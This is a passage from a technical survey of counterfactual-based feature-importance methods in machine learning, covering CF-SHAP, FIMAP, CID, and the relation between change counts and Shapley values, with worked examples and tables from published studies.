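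The rows with one neighbour are equivalent to CounterShapley with the nearest neighbour as the counterfactual. On the home-equity data, their advice was worse than ordinary SHAP's for every $k$, which is a reason for caution about using a single counterfactual. A nearest neighbour usually differs from the applicant in many features that have nothing to do with the decision, so a generator that makes sparser changes might do better. Albini and colleagues found that the best number of neighbours was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

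It is less clear that CF-SHAP's gains come from the new background. Ordinary SHAP provides no directions, so Albini and colleagues took them from the correlation between each feature and the outcome in the training data, while CF-SHAP used its own derived trends. The methods therefore differed in both scores and directions. The wine results suggest that the directions matter a great deal. The training set has only 3,428 wines, so the 1,000 neighbours are a large share of the wines with the other prediction, and the two backgrounds must overlap heavily. Yet CF-SHAP lost by up to 37 points, most likely because of its derived trends. Giving both methods the same directions would separate the effect of the background from that of the directions.

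The advantage at 100 neighbours remained when some of the assumptions changed. The results were similar when people divided their effort in proportion to the scores, and when the change in inputs was measured by straight-line distance in percentiles instead of the sum. CF-SHAP's advice also led to more plausible inputs, meaning inputs closer to their five nearest neighbours in the data.

Every variant of the test kept the other assumptions. They treat a one-percentile change as equally hard for income and debt, and they allow any feature to change, even though nobody can shorten their history of late payments. They also assume that changing one feature never changes another. No actual applicants took part, so the results show how little a simulated person would have to change to reverse a refusal, a standard that favours scores built from counterfactuals. A real applicant who learned that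 income mattered most might look for a better-paid job, or decide that clearing a debt was easier and ignore the ranking.

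## Scoring features by the size and distribution of changes

Change-frequency scores ignore how far a feature moves and leave out changed inputs that keep the same prediction. Two methods use this information. FIMAP scores features by how far they move in the smallest change that flips the prediction. CID scores them by how much their values differ between changes that flip the prediction and changes that don't. In simple models, both ideas can correct errors that come from counting changes. But FIMAP's scores depend on the scale of each feature, and CID can give a score near 0 to features that jointly decide the prediction.

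### Averaging the size of changes

The simplest remedy is to average how far each feature moves. Besides their count with a threshold, Keshtmand and colleagues compute this average for continuous features, as a share of each feature's range:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{|c_{k,j} - x_j|}{\mathrm{range}_j}$$

*Don't Explain Noise* (2022), a paper on counterfactuals for models whose training involves randomness, compares each feature's average absolute change with its predictive importance. The two were very similar on all the datasets, and some of the remaining differences came from limits on how features could change. In data on criminal defendants, for example, the age group could only increase.

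This agreement depends on the generator. In the two-feature model from the section on counting, with weights of 0.45 and 0.1, the weaker feature has to change more to flip the prediction on its own, so a generator that changes one feature at a time gives it the larger score. By contrast, the shortest straight-line move to the threshold lowers $x_1$ by 0.106 and $x_2$ by 0.024. The ratio of these changes is 4.5, the same as that of the weights.

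### FIMAP: learning the smallest change

FIMAP (Feature Importance by Minimal Adversarial Perturbation) looks for this shortest move. Instead of searching afresh for every query instance, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, train a neural network to produce it, in two stages:

1. A surrogate network $s$, with three layers of up to 200 units, learns to imitate the model from a list of inputs and the model's predictions. The original model may not have usable gradients, but the surrogate does.
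2. A perturbation network $g$, with four layers of 100 units and a special output layer for categories, learns to turn any input $x$ into a change $g(x)$. The surrogate stays fixed during this stage and checks whether $x + g(x)$ gets the opposite prediction.

For continuous features, the second stage minimises

$$\sum_{n} \Bigl( -\bar{y}_n \log s(x_n + g(x_n)) - (1-\bar{y}_n) \log\bigl[1 - s(x_n + g(x_n))\bigr] + \lambda \lVert g(x_n) \rVert_2 \Bigr)$$

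where $\bar{y}_n$ is the opposite of the model's prediction for input $x_n$, and $s$ gives the surrogate's probability of class 1. The two logarithmic terms are small when the surrogate is confident of the opposite prediction. The last term charges for the straight-line length of the change. (The published formula has only the first logarithmic term, which would never push an input from class 1 to class 0, but the experiments include changes in both directions.)

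The importance scores are the entries of $-g(x)$. The change $g(x)$ points towards the decision boundary, while LIME's coefficients point away from it, so the minus sign makes the two comparable.

For a categorical feature, the network outputs a probability for each category and samples one using the Gumbel-softmax trick, a smooth approximation of a random draw that allows gradients to pass through. The penalty is a fixed amount $\eta$ if the category changes and zero otherwise.

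#### How closely it matches LIME and SHAP

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues claim that FIMAP recovers the output of feature-weighting methods such as LIME and SHAP. They argue first that in a linear model, the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary is parallel to the model's weight vector, because both are perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is curved but nearly flat close to the query instance, the shortest change gives the weights of a linear approximation there.

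To test this, they trained a random forest on the "half-moons" data, which has two features and classes that form interlocking crescents. Over 2,000 points, the average cosine similarity between FIMAP's scores and LIME's was 0.936, where 1 means that two sets of scores point in the same direction. Excluding the 10% of points with the smallest changes, which lie along the decision boundary, raised the average to 0.964.

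Agreement with LIME was much weaker on a less tidy problem. In *EMAP*, an earlier version of the method, Chapman-Rounds, Schulz and colleagues (2019) drew a straight boundary and then placed a cluster of class 1 points on the wrong side of it. The average similarity to LIME fell to 0.688. In and around the cluster, LIME's scores followed the general trend and did not show that anything was unusual. EMAP's changes were partly wrong there, but they were also extremely small, so the user can at least see that the classification is uncertain.

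These experiments support the claim for LIME in models with two features, but for SHAP the claim fails even in a linear model. The shortest route to a flat boundary runs in the same direction from every point on one side, so FIMAP gives all refused applicants the same relative scores. SHAP instead compares each applicant with the background average, so an applicant with exactly average income gets a score of 0 for income, however heavily the model weights it.

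#### Digits and incomes

The tests on larger data had no such numerical comparison. On images of handwritten digits, the perturbation network made changes in sensible places. It removed part of the left-hand strokes of an 8 to change the classifier's prediction to 3, and partly filled the gaps in a 3 to change the prediction to 8.

The results on census income data are harder to interpret. For a 36-year-old Black man with a predicted income of at most $50,000, FIMAP changed his race to white, his age to 40.5 and his weekly hours from 40 to 42.7. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing his race was sufficient to flip the prediction, but the example doesn't show this because they didn't test that change with his original age and hours. In a second example, FIMAP raised a woman's predicted income by changing her sex and adding nearly eight years to her age, but it also reduced her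 education from 9 years to 5. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suspect that correlations between features in the classifier's boundary are responsible.

The penalties also influence which features stand out. For these examples, the researchers penalised changes to more than one categorical feature at a time. The EMAP examples from the same data changed between two and four categorical features, and for people near the boundary, marital status and occupation dominated. No natural scale compares a new occupation with four more years of age, so the user sets one through $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2.0 and $\lambda$ to 0.1, because lower values of $\eta$ relative to $\lambda$ produced too many changes of category to be informative.

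### CID: comparing successes with failures

FIMAP learns one change per input and keeps no record of changes that fail to alter the prediction. The toy classifier shows why those failures are a useful baseline. Counting over all its counterfactuals gave the unused feature $x_5$ a score of 0.5, but $x_5$ also changes in half of the inputs that keep the original prediction, so changing it evidently makes no difference.

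CID (Counterfactual Importance Distribution) makes this comparison for continuous features. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, describe three steps for a query instance:

1. Use DiCE with random sampling to generate 50 changed inputs that flip the prediction and 50 that do not. Conti and colleagues call these positive and negative counterfactuals, although under the usual definition only the first 50 are counterfactuals.
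2. For each feature $i$, estimate the density of its values in each set. This means placing a small bell curve on each of the 50 values and averaging the curves:
$$p_i(z) = \frac{1}{50h} \sum_{j=1}^{50} K\!\left(\frac{z - c_{j,i}}{h}\right)$$
Here $c_{j,i}$ is the feature's value in the $j$-th successful input, $K$ is the bell curve and $h$ is its width, which a standard formula (Silverman's rule) sets. The failures give a second density, $q_i$, in the same way.
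3. Score the feature as 1 minus the overlap of the two densities:
$$d(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i(z), q_i(z))\, dz}{\int \max(p_i(z), q_i(z))\, dz}$$

The top integral is the area under both curves, and the bottom is the area under at least one of them. The score is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Conti and colleagues also considered pairing successes with failures and averaging the squared differences, but this does not account for how the values are distributed, so two identical but widely spread sets would get a high score.

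In their numerical example, $p$ is 1/2 between 0 and 2. The second density, $q$, is 19/40 between 0 and 2 and 1/60 between 2 and 5. The smaller of the two is 19/40 over a length of 2, an area of 19/20. The larger is 1/2 over a length of 2 plus 1/60 over a length of 3, an area of 21/20. The overlap is therefore 19/21, and the distance is 2/21, or about 0.095. (The paper calls 19/20 the overlap, but that is only the top integral.)

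Real scores also contain noise, because two random samples of 50 values will not match exactly even if the feature has no effect. If both samples came from the same bell-shaped distribution, the average score would be about 0.2, more than twice the distance in the example. Noise may help explain why skin thickness shows a noticeable shift between successes and failures for the first diabetes patient that Conti and colleagues plot, while glucose shows no clear pattern. CID's scores for one patient also vary more between repeated runs than DiCE's counts do.

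The shape of the curve in the second step also affects which features rank highest. When Conti and colleagues replaced the Gaussian curve with two alternatives, only 24 and 27 percent of the top four features for diabetes patients matched the original top four. The data has eight features, so picking four at random would give a 50 percent match on average. Conti and colleagues suggest this is because the alternatives fall off faster and produce sharper densities. In density estimation, the width of the curve usually matters more than its shape, so a difference in effective width might also be the cause.

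#### What the metric proof establishes

Conti and colleagues prove that $d$ is a metric, so it is symmetric, never negative, and 0 only when the densities are the same almost everywhere. It also satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from $p$ to $r$ is at most the distance from $p$ to $q$ plus the distance from $q$ to $r$.

The formula of Conti and colleagues generalises the Jaccard distance between sets, which is 1 minus the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) gives two short proofs of the triangle inequality for sets, and Conti and colleagues extend it to functions. They treat the step from functions with one constant value to sums of such functions as trivial, but an inequality between ratios does not automatically hold for ratios of sums.

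The result is still correct. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, prove the inequality for a much wider class of objects. Their argument needs a measure of size that never falls when an object grows, and for which the sizes of $p$ and $q$ add up to the sizes of their minimum and maximum. The area under a curve has both properties. (Their theorem also requires all sizes to be positive, which fails for the minimum of two densities that don't overlap, but the proof divides only by the sizes of maxima.)

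None of this shows that the score measures importance. The triangle inequality relates three densities, but CID compares only two for each feature. Squaring all the scores would break the inequality without changing the ranking. Because each density has a total area of 1, the score equals $2(1-a)/(2-a)$, where $a$ is the area the two densities share. CID therefore ranks features by shared area alone, and any other decreasing function of $a$ would give the same ranking.

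#### Categorical features and combinations

Conti and colleagues tested CID only on the numerical features of diabetes and heart disease datasets. One could turn each category into a feature with values 0 and 1, but they warn that density estimates from so few distinct values are volatile.

The overlap formula also works without smooth densities. For categorical features, one can replace the integrals with sums and compare each value's share among successes and failures. The table shows this comparison for the toy classifier, using all 22 inputs that flip the prediction and all 10 that keep it, including the query instance.

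| Feature | Changed in successes | Changed in failures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 73% | 0% | 0.84 |
| $x_2$ | 64% | 20% | 0.61 |
| $x_3$ | 55% | 40% | 0.25 |
| $x_4$ | 55% | 40% | 0.25 |
| $x_5$ | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

The features now rank in the order of their votes, and the unused feature scores 0. Neither of the earlier counts managed both.

This works because each feature that matters also changes the odds of success on its own. CID compares one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. On the two-by-two chessboard from the previous section, suppose the query instance is on a black square and the changed inputs cover the board evenly. The successes fill the white squares and the failures fill the black ones. Both sets cover the full width and height evenly, so both features score 0, although together they determine every prediction.

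Correlations can cause the opposite error, a high score for a feature the model doesn't use. DiCE's random sampling treats features as independent, and Conti and colleagues expect that CID would capture dependencies if the generator included them. But if the generator raised education whenever it raised income, education would get a high score even in a model that uses only income.

### What the two methods need and cost

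FIMAP can work from a stored list of inputs and predictions, without further access to the model. CID has to run the model on every changed input to sort successes from failures, and it needs a generator that can return both. With random sampling, neither method needs the model's gradients, so both can explain a random forest.

FIMAP is slow to train but then explains points very quickly. On the half-moons data, training took 53.5 seconds, and explaining 2,000 points then took 0.013 seconds. LIME needed 214 seconds for the same points, so FIMAP takes less time overall, including training, after about 500 explanations. By these figures, FIMAP is about 16,000 times faster than LIME once trained, or slightly more than four orders of magnitude, although Chapman-Rounds and colleagues report five. CID has no training stage, but every explanation requires 100 changed inputs, plus two density estimates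 and a numerical integration for each feature. Conti and colleagues found that generating the inputs took most of the time.

FIMAP gains speed but loses accuracy because its scores describe the surrogate instead of the original model. The surrogate agreed with the random forest on 98 percent of the half-moons test points but only 88 percent of the people in the income data. Retraining also adds some variation. In the EMAP experiments, two training runs on the digits gave changes with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. If a bank updates its loan model, FIMAP needs a new surrogate and a new perturbation network, while CID can query the new model immediately.

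## When change counts and Shapley values give the same scores

Change counts and Shapley values computed from the same counterfactuals can rank the features differently. For example, the counterfactual that sets all five features of the toy classifier to 0 changes every feature, so all five get the same count, but the Shapley values of the prediction range from 7/12 for $x_1$ down to 0 for $x_5$. In 2023, Albini and colleagues proved that the two kinds of score become identical after one adjustment each to the Shapley values, the count, and the counterfactuals. Adjusting the counterfactuals has by far the largest effect on real data, and it also removes most of the advantage that Shapley values have over counting.

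### Scoring the prediction and sharing the credit

Shapley values usually divide up the model's output. This includes CF-SHAP, the version with counterfactuals as the background that Albini and colleagues had proposed earlier. A counterfactual, however, is about the prediction. The first adjustment therefore replaces the output $f$ with the prediction $F$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F\bigl(x_S,\, c_{k,N \setminus S}\bigr)$$

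Here $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the counterfactuals. A feature now receives credit only when restoring the applicant's own value moves the application across the threshold. The scores add up to 1 because the prediction is 1 for the query instance and 0 for every counterfactual.

An example from Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, shows how much this can matter. Their model has three features, all equal to 1 in the query instance, and its output is

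$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The decision is positive if the output is at least 1. With an input of all zeros as the baseline, the Shapley values of the output, which is 22, are 6, 6 and 10, so $A_3$ ranks first. But $A_3$ adds to the output only if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and the output is then already at least 1 without $A_3$. So the Shapley values of the decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

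Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the prediction three years before Albini and colleagues described its use as new to research on feature scores. Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit the idea to Moeyersoms and colleagues, who in 2016 treated the features of a linear model as voters whose votes could push the total past a threshold.

The second adjustment divides each counterfactual's contribution to the count by $m_k$, the number of features it changes:

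$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{1}[c_{k,j} \neq x_j]}{m_k}$$

A counterfactual that changes only income gives income a full point, and one that changes four features gives each of them a quarter. These normalised counts also add up to 1, unlike the raw ones.

Normalising loses some information. Suppose a decision depends on two features. If both must change to reverse it, the only irreducible counterfactual changes both, and each feature has a raw count of 1. If changing either is enough, there are two irreducible counterfactuals with one change each, and each feature has a raw count of 1/2. The normalised counts are 1/2 in both cases. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that the Shapley values of the decision are also 1/2 in both cases. An applicant who sees only these scores can't tell whether to change one feature or both.

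### Necessary, jointly sufficient and spurious changes

The two scores can differ even when their totals are the same, because a count gives equal credit to every change in a counterfactual. Albini and colleagues distinguish three roles that a change can play. A change is necessary if undoing it alone restores the original prediction. It is jointly sufficient with other changes if undoing it alone has no effect, but undoing all of them together restores the original prediction and each one is needed. It is spurious if undoing it never affects the prediction, whatever other changes one undoes.

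The toy classifier's counterfactual (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) contains all three. The loan is still unsecured, but the applicant has a higher income, a longer credit history and less debt, and no longer rents.

| Change | Role | Normalised count | Shapley value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income ($x_2$) | Necessary | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Longer credit history ($x_3$) | Jointly sufficient with $x_4$ | 1/4 | 1/6 |
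| Less debt ($x_4$) | Jointly sufficient with $x_3$ | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| No longer renting ($x_5$) | Spurious | 1/4 | 0 |

As an example, Albini and colleagues use the counterfactual that sets every feature to 0, and they call its change to $x_1$ necessary. The change doesn't meet their definition, because restoring $x_1$ while the other features stay at 0 still leaves an approval. However, the refusal cannot return unless $x_1$ is restored. The mistake seems to have the same origin as the paper's list of irreducible counterfactuals, which confuses changes that reverse a refusal with restorations that bring it back.

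The third adjustment allows only irreducible counterfactuals, in which every change is necessary. One can always make a reducible counterfactual irreducible by undoing some of its changes. Albini and colleagues wrote a search that undoes changes one at a time, abandons a branch as soon as the original prediction returns, and keeps the result whose features move the fewest percentiles in total. For some models, this search can stop at a counterfactual that is still reducible, because undoing either of two changes alone restores the original prediction but undoing both does not.

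Undoing changes can also produce an unlikely person, such as one with a surgeon's salary and no medical degree. Albini and colleagues accept this because they want the scores to describe the model, not the relationships between features in the data.

### The theorem and its proof

After all three adjustments, every feature's Shapley value equals its normalised count, whichever generator produced the counterfactuals. We only need to prove this for a single counterfactual, because averaging $v$ over several counterfactuals also averages the Shapley values. Merrick and Taly (2019) used this decomposition in *The Explanation Game* to explain what SHAP scores mean.

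Suppose an irreducible counterfactual changes $m$ features, and we restore the applicant's own values one feature at a time, in random order. Restoring an unchanged feature has no effect, so it gets no credit. Undoing any one or more of the changes brings back the original prediction, so the first changed feature to be restored gets the full credit of 1 and the later ones get none. Each changed feature is equally likely to come first among the $m$, so each has a Shapley value of $1/m$, the same as its normalised count.

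The toy classifier has three irreducible counterfactuals: one changes $x_1$ alone, one changes $x_2$ and $x_3$, and one changes $x_2$ and $x_4$. Counting gives $x_1$ one full point, $x_2$ two half points, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ a half point each. Dividing by three gives scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

The Shapley scores stay the same if the calculation treats all three counterfactuals as one background. Then $v(S)$ is the share of them in which $S$ contains at least one changed feature. Feature $x_1$ always adds 1/3 when it joins, because one counterfactual changes only $x_1$. Feature $x_3$ adds 1/3 if it joins before $x_2$ and nothing otherwise, so its average is 1/6. The same is true of $x_4$. Feature $x_2$ adds 1/3 for each of $x_3$ and $x_4$ that it precedes, and it precedes each of them half the time, so its average is 1/3.

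The sets in the paper would fail this check. One counterfactual changes $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the other changes $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the normalised counts for $x_1$ to $x_5$ are 5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. But the Shapley values give all the credit to $x_1$, because changing $x_1$ is enough in both counterfactuals and the other changes are spurious.

### Shapley values against other backgrounds

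Under the theorem, change counts equal Shapley values computed against one particular background. The same formula gives different scores when the background contains other inputs, even if they are also counterfactuals. The table shows this for the toy classifier, with every score explaining its prediction.

| Feature | 3 irreducible counterfactuals, either score | All 22 counterfactuals, normalised count | All 22 counterfactuals, Shapley value | All 32 inputs, Shapley value |
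|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| $x_2$ | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| $x_3$ | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| $x_4$ | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| $x_5$ | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The last column adds up to only 0.69 because ten of the 32 inputs have the same prediction as the query instance, which leaves nothing to explain.)

Lack of security, $x_1$, has three votes and low income, $x_2$, has two, but the irreducible counterfactuals give them equal scores. Over all 22 counterfactuals, $x_1$ gets three times as much Shapley credit as $x_2$. Many of these counterfactuals change $x_1$ along with other features, and the Shapley value credits $x_1$ with flipping the prediction in most orders of making those changes. The only irreducible counterfactual that changes $x_1$ changes nothing else, so the irreducible counterfactuals provide no such comparison between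 $x_1$ and other features.

The tie also depends on $x_2$ having only two possible partners. With the ten partners from the section on counting, the normalised count would be 5/11 for $x_2$ and 1/11 for $x_1$. Normalising therefore doesn't fix the problem with the raw count, and by the theorem, Shapley values computed against the eleven irreducible counterfactuals have the same problem. The Shapley values would be 0.42 for $x_2$ and 0.51 for $x_1$ if they were computed instead against the single counterfactual that changes every relevant feature.

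Ordinary backgrounds can also give odd scores. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. Although the model treats the two features alike, SHAP scores sex at 0.05 and lifting at 0.45 for a man who lifts well when the background follows their invented applicant pool, in which 90 percent are men. Both features score 0.375 if the background gives all four combinations equal weight. They would both score 0.5 if the background were the two irreducible counterfactuals, each of which changes one feature.

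### A weaker condition

Change counts and Shapley values always give the same scores for irreducible counterfactuals, and they do for some reducible ones too. Suppose a decision depends on two features and changing either is enough to reverse it. A counterfactual that changes both is reducible, but the two changes have the same effect, so both methods give each feature a score of 1/2.

Albini and colleagues define a condition, equal maximal sparsity, that covers exactly the single counterfactuals for which the scores agree. It uses Harsanyi dividends, which measure what a set of changes achieves beyond the contributions of the smaller sets inside it. Let $u(T)$ be 1 if the changes in $T$ flip the prediction and 0 if they do not. The dividend of $T$ is

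$$\Delta_T = u(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} \Delta_R$$

and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of $\Delta_T / |T|$ over all the sets $T$ that contain it. The condition is that this sum is the same for every changed feature. As the sums add up to 1, each must then be $1/m$.

In an irreducible counterfactual, only the full set of changes has a nonzero dividend, and its members share it equally. In the example where changing either feature is enough, each change has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1, which leaves $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ for each. The condition fails for the toy counterfactual that changes $x_1$ through $x_4$, where the sum is $1 - 1/3 - 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12$ for $x_1$ but $1/2 - 1/3 - 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/12$ for $x_3$. None of those four changes is spurious, so removing spurious changes is not enough to make the two scores agree.

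The condition is of little practical use because checking it amounts to computing the Shapley values and seeing whether they are equal, as Albini and colleagues more or less acknowledge. It also stops being necessary when scores are averaged over several counterfactuals, since differences can cancel. Suppose one counterfactual reverses a refusal through a large increase in income and also includes a trivial cut in debt, while another reverses it through a large cut in debt and includes a trivial increase in income. The normalised count gives income and debt 1/2 each for both counterfactuals. The Shapley value gives everything to income for the first and everything to debt for the second, which also averages to 1/2 each.

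### Other ways to divide the credit

The Shapley value is one of several power indices, which game theorists use to measure voters' influence. Any index that divides the credit equally among the changes of an irreducible counterfactual gives the normalised count. Albini and colleagues name the Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices as examples.

For the Banzhaf index, this also requires dividing each counterfactual's values by their total before averaging. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines a player's Banzhaf value as its average contribution over all combinations of the other players, weighted equally. In an irreducible counterfactual with $m$ changes, restoring a feature makes a difference only if the other $m-1$ features all keep their changed values, which happens in one combination out of $2^{m-1}$. Each feature therefore gets 1/2 when there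 are two changes, as required, but 1/4 instead of 1/3 when there are three. Without the division, a feature that appears in two counterfactuals with four changes each would get half as much credit as a feature in one counterfactual with two changes, although their normalised counts are equal.

The other two indices use minimal winning coalitions. The Holler-Packel index (the Public Good index from an earlier section) counts the coalitions that contain a player, and the Deegan-Packel index divides one point equally among the members of each coalition. Albini and colleagues apply an index to one counterfactual at a time and then average, so both indices reproduce the normalised count. Applying them once to the whole model gives a different result. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) do this in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, using the minimal sets of features whose current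 values guarantee a prediction. The same formulas also work for the minimal sets of features to change.

| Feature | Votes | Sets to change: Holler-Packel | Sets to change: Deegan-Packel | Sets to keep: Holler-Packel | Sets to keep: Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5/6 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
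| $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the sets to change, the Holler-Packel index is three times the raw count, and the Deegan-Packel index is three times the normalised count. Biradar and colleagues derive both indices from the same conditions except for the total that the scores must reach, so on this view, choosing between raw and normalised counts means choosing that total. Deegan-Packel scores add up to the number of sets, and Holler-Packel scores add up to the number of features in those sets, with a feature counted once for each set it belongs to.

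Only the Deegan-Packel index of the sets to keep ranks all the features in the order of their votes. This is specific to the example, because swapping AND with OR in the toy classifier turns each kind of set into the other. Ignatiev and colleagues describe this duality, in which each set of one kind is a minimal set that shares a feature with every set of the other kind. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) gives a simple model whose features the Holler-Packel index ranks badly. Such examples are harder to find for Deegan-Packel, according to the paper, but that index lacks some other desirable properties.

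Both indices also ignore all non-minimal sets. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, argue that sets that don't guarantee the prediction are also informative. Their scores measure how well each feature rules out inputs with a different prediction.

### How much each adjustment changes real rankings

Albini and colleagues tested the adjustments on XGBoost models for three datasets: HELOC (the home-equity data) and Lending Club, both also used in the test of CF-SHAP, and Adult (census incomes, 12 features). They explained 1,000 examples, using the 100 nearest neighbours with the opposite prediction as counterfactuals for each, and compared the rankings before and after each adjustment.

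They compared pairs of rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The last column below shows the share in the same order, calculated from the correlation assuming no ties.

| Adjustment | Rank correlation, before and after | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the counts | 0.97 to 0.99 | 98.5 to 99.5% |
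| Prediction instead of output, original neighbours | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Prediction instead of output, irreducible counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 | 97 to 98.5% |
| Irreducible counterfactuals, Shapley-based scores | 0.43 to 0.84 | 71.5 to 92% |
| Irreducible counterfactuals, counts | 0.03 to 0.77 | 51.5 to 88.5% |

Normalising hardly changed the rankings, probably because most neighbours differ from the applicant in a similar number of features. If every counterfactual has the same number of changes, dividing by that number doesn't affect the order. Normalising matters more when the number of changes varies, as in the toy classifier, where it turned a two-to-one lead for $x_2$ into a tie.

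Requiring irreducible counterfactuals had a much larger effect. In the case with the lowest agreement, the counts before and after ordered barely more than half of all pairs the same way, about as many as two random rankings would. Most of what the original count measured in that case was unrelated to which changes were needed to alter the prediction. The Shapley-based scores changed less because spurious changes never contribute to them. They still changed considerably, since undoing changes brings every counterfactual closer to the applicant and so alters the background. The theorem doesn't justify either of the original scores, because the two agree only after both have changed.

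When the counterfactuals are nearest neighbours, a count of changes will include many differences that are irrelevant to the decision, because two real borrowers seldom have identical values for income, debt and account age. DiCE tries to undo unnecessary changes after its search, so counts from its counterfactuals may be less distorted, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is irreducible. FLEX, which Keshtmand and colleagues designed to accept counterfactuals from any generator, doesn't guarantee this either. Its threshold doesn't fix the problem, because an unnecessary change can be as large as a necessary one.

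Albini and colleagues warn against using counts without a sparsity condition to find out which features the model uses. The condition is quick to check for short counterfactuals. A counterfactual with four changes has 14 smaller combinations of changes to test, and it is irreducible if none of them flips the prediction. Each further change roughly doubles the number of combinations.

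## How the counterfactual generator affects the ranking

Two analysts can explain the same decision by the same model, count changes in the same way, and still rank the features differently because they used different generators. A score built from counterfactuals therefore describes the model and the generator together. In the toy classifier, the change-frequency scores for the refused applicant vary a great deal:

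| Counterfactuals that the generator returns | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nearest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The three irreducible ones | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| All 22 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Only the one that changes every feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A generator that returns only the nearest counterfactual gives all the importance to $x_1$, the lack of security. A generator that changes every feature gives all five the same score, including $x_5$, which the model does not use. Shapley values of the prediction would keep $x_5$ at 0 in every row, but the score of $x_1$ would still range from 0.33 to 1.

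### How many features real generators change

Ignatiev and colleagues compared three generators against formally guaranteed explanations on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. They trained an XGBoost model and a small neural network on each dataset. The generators were DiCE with random sampling, Wachter and colleagues' method, and Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the query instance until the prediction flips. Each had to return one counterfactual per prediction.

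To find the formal explanation, an algorithm starts with all the features and removes them one at a time. It keeps a removal if an exact solver can still flip the prediction by changing only the remaining features. The result is one of the minimal sets of features to change discussed in the section on counting. The table gives the average size of this set and, for each generator, the average number of features its counterfactuals change in the query instance.

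| Data and model | DiCE | Growing Spheres | Wachter et al. | Formal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, XGBoost | 2.31 | 3.51 | 20.59 | 1.97 |
| All datasets, neural network | 2.08 | 9.84 | 20.12 | 2.06 |
| Biodegradation, XGBoost | 3.60 | 4.49 | 22.77 | 2.67 |
| Biodegradation, neural network | 1.69 | 10.07 | 22.61 | 1.15 |

With one counterfactual per input, the global change-frequency scores add up to the average number of features changed per counterfactual. The biodegradation data has 41 features, so for the same neural network the average feature would score 0.04 with DiCE and 0.55 with the method of Wachter and colleagues.

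Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the generators. The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. The version tested also starts from a random existing record with the desired prediction, which probably differs from the query instance in most features. Its target is a probability of 1, although crossing the threshold would be enough.

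DiCE sometimes changes fewer features than the formal explanation. The formal set has no unnecessary members, but it may not be the smallest possible set. On the "promoters" data, which has 58 features, DiCE changed 4.20 features on average for the neural network, compared with 6.12 for the formal explanation. Across all datasets, the formal explanation changed no more features than DiCE in 87 percent of cases for XGBoost and 80 percent for the neural networks.

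#### Measuring unnecessary changes

The XGBoost model for the promoters data uses only one of the 58 features, so any change to another feature is spurious. Growing Spheres changed only the used feature. DiCE changed 1.44 features on average, and the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 40.72, which would give the 57 unused features an average score of 0.70. The used feature would still rank first with a score of 1, because every counterfactual has to change it.

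Even this lead can disappear. On another dataset, "threeOf9", the XGBoost model uses three of the nine features. Wachter and colleagues' method found counterfactuals for only 9 of the 200 inputs, and each counterfactual changed all nine features. Every feature would therefore score 1, as in the last row of the table for the toy classifier.

For models that use most of their features, Ignatiev and colleagues provide a different check. For each counterfactual, they found a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the new prediction, whatever the values of the other features. If a changed feature is not in this set, undoing that change cannot restore the original prediction, so the counterfactual is reducible.

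| Model | DiCE | Growing Spheres | Wachter et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 22.6% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Neural network | 9.2% | 6.1% | 82.6% |

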